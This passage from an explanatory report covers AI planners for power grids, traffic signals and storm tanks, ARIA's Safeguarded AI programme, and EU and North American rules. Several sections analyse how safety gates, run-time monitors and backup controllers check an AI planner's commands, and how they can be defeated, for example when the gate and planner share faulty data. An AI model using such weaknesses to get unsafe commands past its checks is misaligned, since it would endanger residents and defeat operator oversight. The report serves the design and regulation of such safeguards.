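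SAGEflex's main published result is a controller for 1,000 simulated homes on a 123-bus feeder. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) gives each home a small neural network that controls one device: a battery, a heat pump or a generator. Each neural network uses only local information, such as the electricity price and the voltage at the home. During training, a power-flow simulation calculates the combined effect of all the homes, and the penalty for breaking the voltage limit grows while violations continue. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

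On one January test day, home controllers trained without the voltage penalty pushed the voltage to 108.6% of normal, above the 105% limit. With the penalty, the peak fell to just under 106%, and the day's cost rose by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over the month, GradMAP cost about 12% less than a baseline that left the batteries idle and ran the generators at full power.

This is a good result for a trained controller, but the violation on the January test day disproves the claim that the controller always keeps the voltage within 105%. For a proof to be possible, SAGEflex would need a different controller, a separate device that corrects its commands, or a specification that allows small violations. The proof would also have to cover all 1,000 neural networks together, since each home's voltage depends on what the other homes do.

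The University of Exeter's SAINTES project concerns energy decisions. Two of its listed researchers have since worked on a benchmark, *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), though this may be separate from the project. It provides five simulated tasks, including scheduling 54 generators on a 118-bus network and coordinating 12 devices on a 141-bus network. The software records overloads and other violations separately from the controller's reward, so violations remain visible even when costs are low. The benchmark tests controllers in simulation but includes no mathematical proofs.

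The project on ageing infrastructure pairs the AI company Mind Foundry with the engineering firm WSP. Britain spends £1.5 billion a year maintaining about 100,000 bridges and other road and rail structures, whose average age is over 50 years. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* describes planned agents that would track each structure's condition, predict its deterioration and schedule repairs. It also reports that WSP cut inspection time by 30% with Mind Foundry's Windward Inspect. That product collects inspection data, so the time saved isn't evidence that an AI planner can schedule repairs safely.

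None of the three projects has reported a verified controller, so the figures of 1,000 homes and 141 buses describe simulations. Grids are probably a better place to start than bridges. Dalrymple wanted early applications with settled basic science and behaviour that was predictable in principle. Engineers know the equations for power flow, but a bridge's corrosion rate depends on salt, drainage and hidden defects that inspectors may not have measured.

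### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The programme originally set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to adapt powerful AI models to write the mathematical models, search for proofs and train controllers. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled this plan shortly before the deadline for final proposals and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple said ordinary commercial models would probably soon learn most of the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop, while better tools would become more useful as the models improved. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

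ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded AI for physical infrastructure. The original call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), had planned £8.4 million for it. First-phase projects could continue to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions, according to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The page again gives faster AI progress as the reason for dropping the second phase. ARIA had hoped that developers might not release high-risk AI openly but concluded that this hope had proved wrong, so defending computer systems became more urgent.

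The May 2026 thesis made cybersecurity the programme's first focus. Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, argues that AI now writes software faster than people can verify it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

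Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with proven safety limits. He thought this might be in their interest if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems kept more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient without waiting for an agreement.

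ARIA changed course before anyone had built a full gatekeeper for a power grid, so these decisions don't show that proof failed there. They make the programme less likely to demonstrate such a gatekeeper before it ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists energy and transport among the later applications.

Cybersecurity work could also protect cities. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. Such a firewall could help ensure that every command goes through the approval gate, one of the assumptions behind TwinGridShield's proof. But even a perfect firewall would let through a bad plan from an authorised planner.

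### A proof about the wrong tank

The main objection to this approach is that the proof covers the model and the specification, while the city may behave differently. In the tank example, let c be the level at which the controller orders the inlet shut, e the largest amount by which the gauge can read low, and r the most the level can rise in a minute. The true level stays below

c + e + 2r,

because the water can rise for one minute before the controller sees the high reading and for another while the valve responds. With c = 4.5, e = 0 and r = 0.2, this gives 4.9 metres. If an unusual storm raises the level by 0.4 metres a minute, it gives 5.3 and the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but it describes a tank with a gentler inflow. TwinGridShield had the same problem when the true line ratings were lower than those in its model.

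The specification can also be incomplete. When the inlet shuts, the storm water has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a street. A controller proven never to let the tank overflow could still flood the street every time it rains.

One reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. If engineers allow for a rise of 0.4 metres a minute and a gauge that reads up to 0.1 metres low, the controller has to shut the inlet at 4.1 metres instead of 4.5. That gives up some of the tank's storage, just as safety margins on power lines give up some of their capacity. Dalrymple wants models to handle uncertainty both when the probabilities are known, such as how often a heavy storm occurs, and when they aren't. For example, if engineers realise that an old pipe might still feed the tank, the proof should hold whether or not it does, but it won't cover a pipe that nobody thought of.

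Run-time monitoring can catch some of what the modellers missed by comparing incoming data with the proof's assumptions. Suppose the model assumes the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute, but it rises from 3.9 to 4.3 metres between readings. The monitor can order the inlet shut immediately, and the level stops at 4.7 metres. Without the monitor, the inlet would stay open until the next reading, 4.7 metres, and the level would reach 5.1. The monitor can't prevent an overflow if the storm begins when the tank is nearly full. If the level starts at 4.49 metres, the first abnormal reading is 4.89, and the tank overflows before the valve closes. The monitor may also miss the problem if it relies on the same broken gauge as the controller, which would be a shared-evidence failure.

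Dalrymple suggests combining the main controller with a simpler backup. Before each action, a program must verify that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it can't verify this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that the backup can recover from the current state. This is stronger than relying on rollback, which failed on the European grid in 2006, because the system must confirm that it can recover before it acts. The check still depends on the model, so a serious enough error in the model could defeat both controllers.

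People also have to audit the model and the specification. Ammann says that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is funding tools that would show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A tool might simulate the tank's inlet closing in heavy rain so that reviewers consider where the water would go. Reviewing one specification carefully is easier than judging hundreds of commands in a storm, but a reviewer can still miss an omission, as Columbia Gas's engineers did in Lawrence, and a mistake in the specification could affect every command.

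The reviewers also need to know that the proof applies to the software in use. If a utility updates the controller but keeps the old certificate, the proof may no longer apply.

These replies are fairly convincing for a tank or a pump, where engineers can measure the important quantities and list most possible failures. They are much weaker for a whole city, because drivers, repair crews and separate utilities interact in ways that no model fully covers.

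### Who decides what risk to allow

Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of a specification:

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI did nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

The limit means little without a time period. It allows such harm about once every 27 years if it applies to each day, but about once every 14 months if it applies to each hour.

Measuring harm against what would have happened if the planner had done nothing is also a choice. If an AI planner fails to cut demand and a blackout follows, this specification counts no harm, because the blackout would have happened anyway. For a planner that replaces human operators, a better baseline would be what competent operators would have done. The specification also does not include the harm a planner prevents, so an action that prevents ten injuries but causes one to somebody else counts only as harm.

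The 2024 thesis leaves these choices to "diverse groups of stakeholders", who would discuss acceptable risks, agree on specifications and decide whether to put each system into use. ARIA funded six teams to study these social and legal questions. A team at the University of Warwick is working on how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences, and one at the AI & Democracy Foundation is studying how public deliberation could produce specifications.

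This research doesn't give any group authority over a city's equipment. The utility or city department that installs a controller would probably write the specification, within the limits its regulator sets. Its interests may differ from those of the people at risk. If the tank's inlet shuts at a lower level, the homes beside the tank are safer but the street floods more often. In a simple vote, 900 households near the tank could outvote 100 on the street, so the city might also need to limit how often any one household can be flooded.

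## What governments require of AI in traffic and utility control

Governments have mostly offered advice about AI to the operators of traffic signals and utilities. The European Union has also passed a binding law, but its requirements for AI in critical infrastructure don't take effect until 2 December 2027. In North America, the binding rules for power grids were written for other software and apply to AI planners indirectly.

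### Advice from nine security agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, led the work. The other authors were the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is advice and not law, so it carries no penalties. It has four principles:

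- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it means for data security and dependence on suppliers.
- Establish who is responsible for the AI, and how to test it and check that it complies with the rules.
- Build in oversight and fail-safes, and include the AI in plans for handling incidents.

The agencies warn most strongly about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect predictive machine-learning models to run close to the equipment, and language models to run mainly in office networks on exported data. The assistant for the Greek grid roughly fits this advice because it can't operate a switch. Grid-Agent would not fit if a utility let its plans open real switches.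 It is less clear whether the advice allows a language model behind a gate such as TwinGridShield, where the model proposes the switching but a fixed program makes the safety decision.

CISA and ASD's ACSC state that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They want operators to agree on everyone's role before an incident and to log the AI's actions under its own identity. They also advise limiting how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, although there is little evidence on how well control-room staff catch bad advice from AI.

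Testing should start on purpose-built equipment and move on to realistic systems that include real hardware before the AI goes into service for further tests. The hardware stage can expose delays between a command and its effect, which caused the largest losses in the Sim2Signal experiments.

Operators should also set a threshold of poor performance at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. The fallback works only if staff can still run the equipment by hand, so the agencies recommend maintaining those skills. They also suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings. This is a manual version of the independent meter check that Xia tested.

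Finally, the agencies prefer to keep AI outside the control network. The network sends out the data the AI needs, and the AI has no persistent connection back in. This suits a planner that only advises, but one that operates switches needs a route for its commands, and the operator must ensure that every command passes through a gate.

The guidance includes a worked example about an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25%. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the AI fails to predict a failure, which would usually be worse. An early replacement could also be dangerous if the backup generator were out for repair at the time.

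### What counts as a safety component in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems meant to be "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The entry doesn't mention sewers or storm drains. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, includes a system that predicts sewage overflows, but only because the overflow affects drinking water. The storm-water tank from the previous section would probably fall outside the category, even if its controller flooded a street.

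Which requirements apply then depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A signal planner sold only to reduce delay could therefore still be a safety component.

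Lawyers disagree about which systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the test based on failure can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidance as a "narrow gateway". On that reading, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes tools that merely inform or optimise. The organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU law, so the same signal planner could be high-risk in one city but not in another.

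The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition. The guidelines don't bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. These are some of the draft examples:

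| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes |
| Water | Acts as a pressure sensor | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicts pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant but can't intervene |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdowns | Warns the control centre of a likely outage |

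The reasoning behind the examples is inconsistent. A system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges is classed as high-risk partly because the bridge can operate without it, which makes it an extra safety device like an emergency button. A traffic analysis tool is classed as not high-risk partly because traffic systems can function without it. Both statements may be true, but the ability to operate without a tool can't be a good reason for both classifications.

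The two electricity examples are also hard to distinguish, because both systems detect problems and leave the decision to an operator. The Commission excludes the warning system partly on the ground that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But a missed warning can matter more, as it did when MISO's estimator failed in 2003.

The gas example assumes that the separate safety systems are really separate, which the two regulators at Winthrop Avenue were not.

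### What the law will require

Article 9 of the Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable dangers, reduce them, and test the system against metrics defined beforehand. For a signal planner, those dangers should include giving the main road a green light while a pedestrian is still in the last lane. The Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so the supplier makes the first judgement.

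Article 12 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires that the system be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden failure, but it may be too short to trace a planning error. Columbia Gas first reviewed the Lawrence project about two years before the explosions. A utility that uses AI to plan repairs should keep its logs at least until the work is finished.

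Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resistance to errors and cyberattacks. The supplier must state the accuracy level in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum figure. It also doesn't require the gate that checks a planner's actions to use different data from the planner, so a system might comply and still fail because both relied on the same faulty data.

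Article 14 requires a design for human oversight that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely is easy for a signal planner, because the junction can go back to its stored timings, but it is harder on a grid. In the earlier example with two 80 MW lines, an operator who pressed "stop" after the agent had opened one line, but before it cut demand, would leave 100 MW on the other. The supplier would have to make every intermediate step safe, or have the agent complete or undo the plan before stopping.

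Of the systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. Suppliers of infrastructure AI will assess their own systems, although the authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public bodies, which include most city traffic departments.

The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

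The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy. A supplier that sells one feeder-switching agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private utilities for years without meeting the new requirements. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a language-model planner whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. A new model can change the planner's behaviour completely even if the other software stays the same, so regulators would have good reason to count the replacement as a significant change.

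### A timing adviser, a feeder agent and a planning twin

The joint guidance is easy to apply to a tool that recommends signal timings and leaves engineers to enter them, as Green Light does. The city should put the recommendations through its usual procedure for approving changes, and the tool needs no connection to the signals. Under the Commission's draft, the tool is probably not high-risk, because it doesn't directly trigger changes. If the same software adjusted the lights itself, it would match one of the high-risk examples. A related example, about a system that gives some road users priority, mentions the danger of obstructing ambulances.

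The law itself is less clear about whether a tool that only gives advice is high-risk. If the tool recommends cutting the side street's green from 19 seconds to 12 and an engineer accepts, pedestrians are in danger, but the supplier could reply that the engineer made the decision. In Article 14 of the AI Act, however, the EU warns about automation bias particularly in systems that give people recommendations, so it evidently expects some advisory tools to be high-risk. The supplier's argument would be weaker still if a city set the software to apply every recommendation automatically. The city could also become legally responsible as the provider, because it would have changed the tool's purpose.

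An agent that opens and closes switches on neighbourhood feeders controls equipment directly, and the security agencies urge caution with any AI that does so, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. If the agent is a language model, their advice against using such models for safety decisions also applies. A utility that used such an agent would need a gate, a conventional system to take over, and limits on what the agent could do on its own.

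The agent is the most likely of the three to be high-risk under the AI Act, because a wrong command can overload a line or cut power to a patient's ventilator, but none of the Commission's examples describes AI that operates grid switches. Relays protect the lines independently, but they do not protect customers. A supplier would therefore have a weak case against high-risk status if it cited the relays and called the agent an optimiser that reduces energy losses. The case would be stronger if an operator approved every command, because the agent would then resemble the outage-warning system in the draft.

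The purpose test can also discourage utilities from adding safety checks. If the utility adds a second AI system to catch the agent's unsafe commands, that system is easier to classify as high-risk than the agent, because its purpose is plainly safety. If a supplier could get the agent classed as an optimiser, adding the checker would mean more legal work. Applying the failure test firmly to the agent would remove most of the incentive to leave the checker out.

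The third system is a planning twin with no live connection, which engineers use to decide where to build a substation or a bus lane. It is almost certainly not high-risk under the draft, and a twin built only from equations that engineers wrote may not count as AI at all. The security agencies would worry mainly about its data, because network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to an attacker for years. The twin therefore needs protection even though it can't send a command.

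The planning twin's classification could change if a utility used its line ratings in a gate that approves live switching. If the twin is an AI system, that new purpose could make it high-risk and make the utility its provider. The original supplier normally has to help by sharing technical documents and known weaknesses, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Utilities should look for such a clause before they buy. Wrong line ratings might do little harm in a planning office, but in Rafy's experiment they let many unsafe commands through the gate.

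### Grid rules in the United States and Canada

North American operators can use the joint guidance, which U.S. and Canadian agencies helped write. Binding reliability standards also apply to utilities, whatever software they use. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States.

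Transmission operators and regional coordinators such as MISO must make sure that the state of the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. If an AI system doing this fails, they still have to meet the deadline. The people who run the transmission grid in real time must also hold a NERC certificate. This keeps a qualified person in the control room but doesn't stop that person from accepting everything an AI planner recommends.

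These standards mainly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. The feeder agent would work at lower voltages, where state and provincial regulators set most of the rules. A utility could therefore face strict national standards for a transmission line and much looser rules for the feeders that the line supplies, even if the same planner controlled both.

### Binding rules or flexibility

The 2003 blackout is a good argument for binding rules. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time, and investigators found that FirstEnergy and MISO had violated several of them. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties, and the US Congress did so in 2005. Advice on AI has the same weakness as voluntary standards, because the operators most likely to ignore it may be the ones who need it most. Another reason for binding rules, given in Recital 55 of the AI Act,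 is that a failure in critical infrastructure could endanger lives on a large scale.

The European Union gives its reasons for flexibility in the preamble to its 2026 amendment. Consultations had shown that companies needed clearer rules, and delays in issuing standards had made compliance harder than expected. The old definition of a safety component could also have covered systems that posed little danger. The security agencies add that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing and that timing requirements for control systems differ greatly between sectors, so a detailed rule that suits a reservoir could be useless for a traffic signal.

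The lack of standards is a convincing reason to delay the duties, since an operator can't follow a standard that nobody has written, but a less convincing reason to leave them voluntary. Detailed rules, however, can miss some kinds of accident. The regulator station at Winthrop Avenue met the federal rules and still failed, because the examples in those rules were of other kinds.

Regulators could set the safety results that operators must achieve and let them choose the method. For example, they could require that no planner can shorten a pedestrian crossing time, and that the grid can survive another failure after every switching step. A utility could meet the second requirement with a power-flow gate, a large safety margin or a mathematical proof. An inspector could then test the utility's method by sending unsafe commands, including some based on false records, to a copy of the system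 and counting how many get through.
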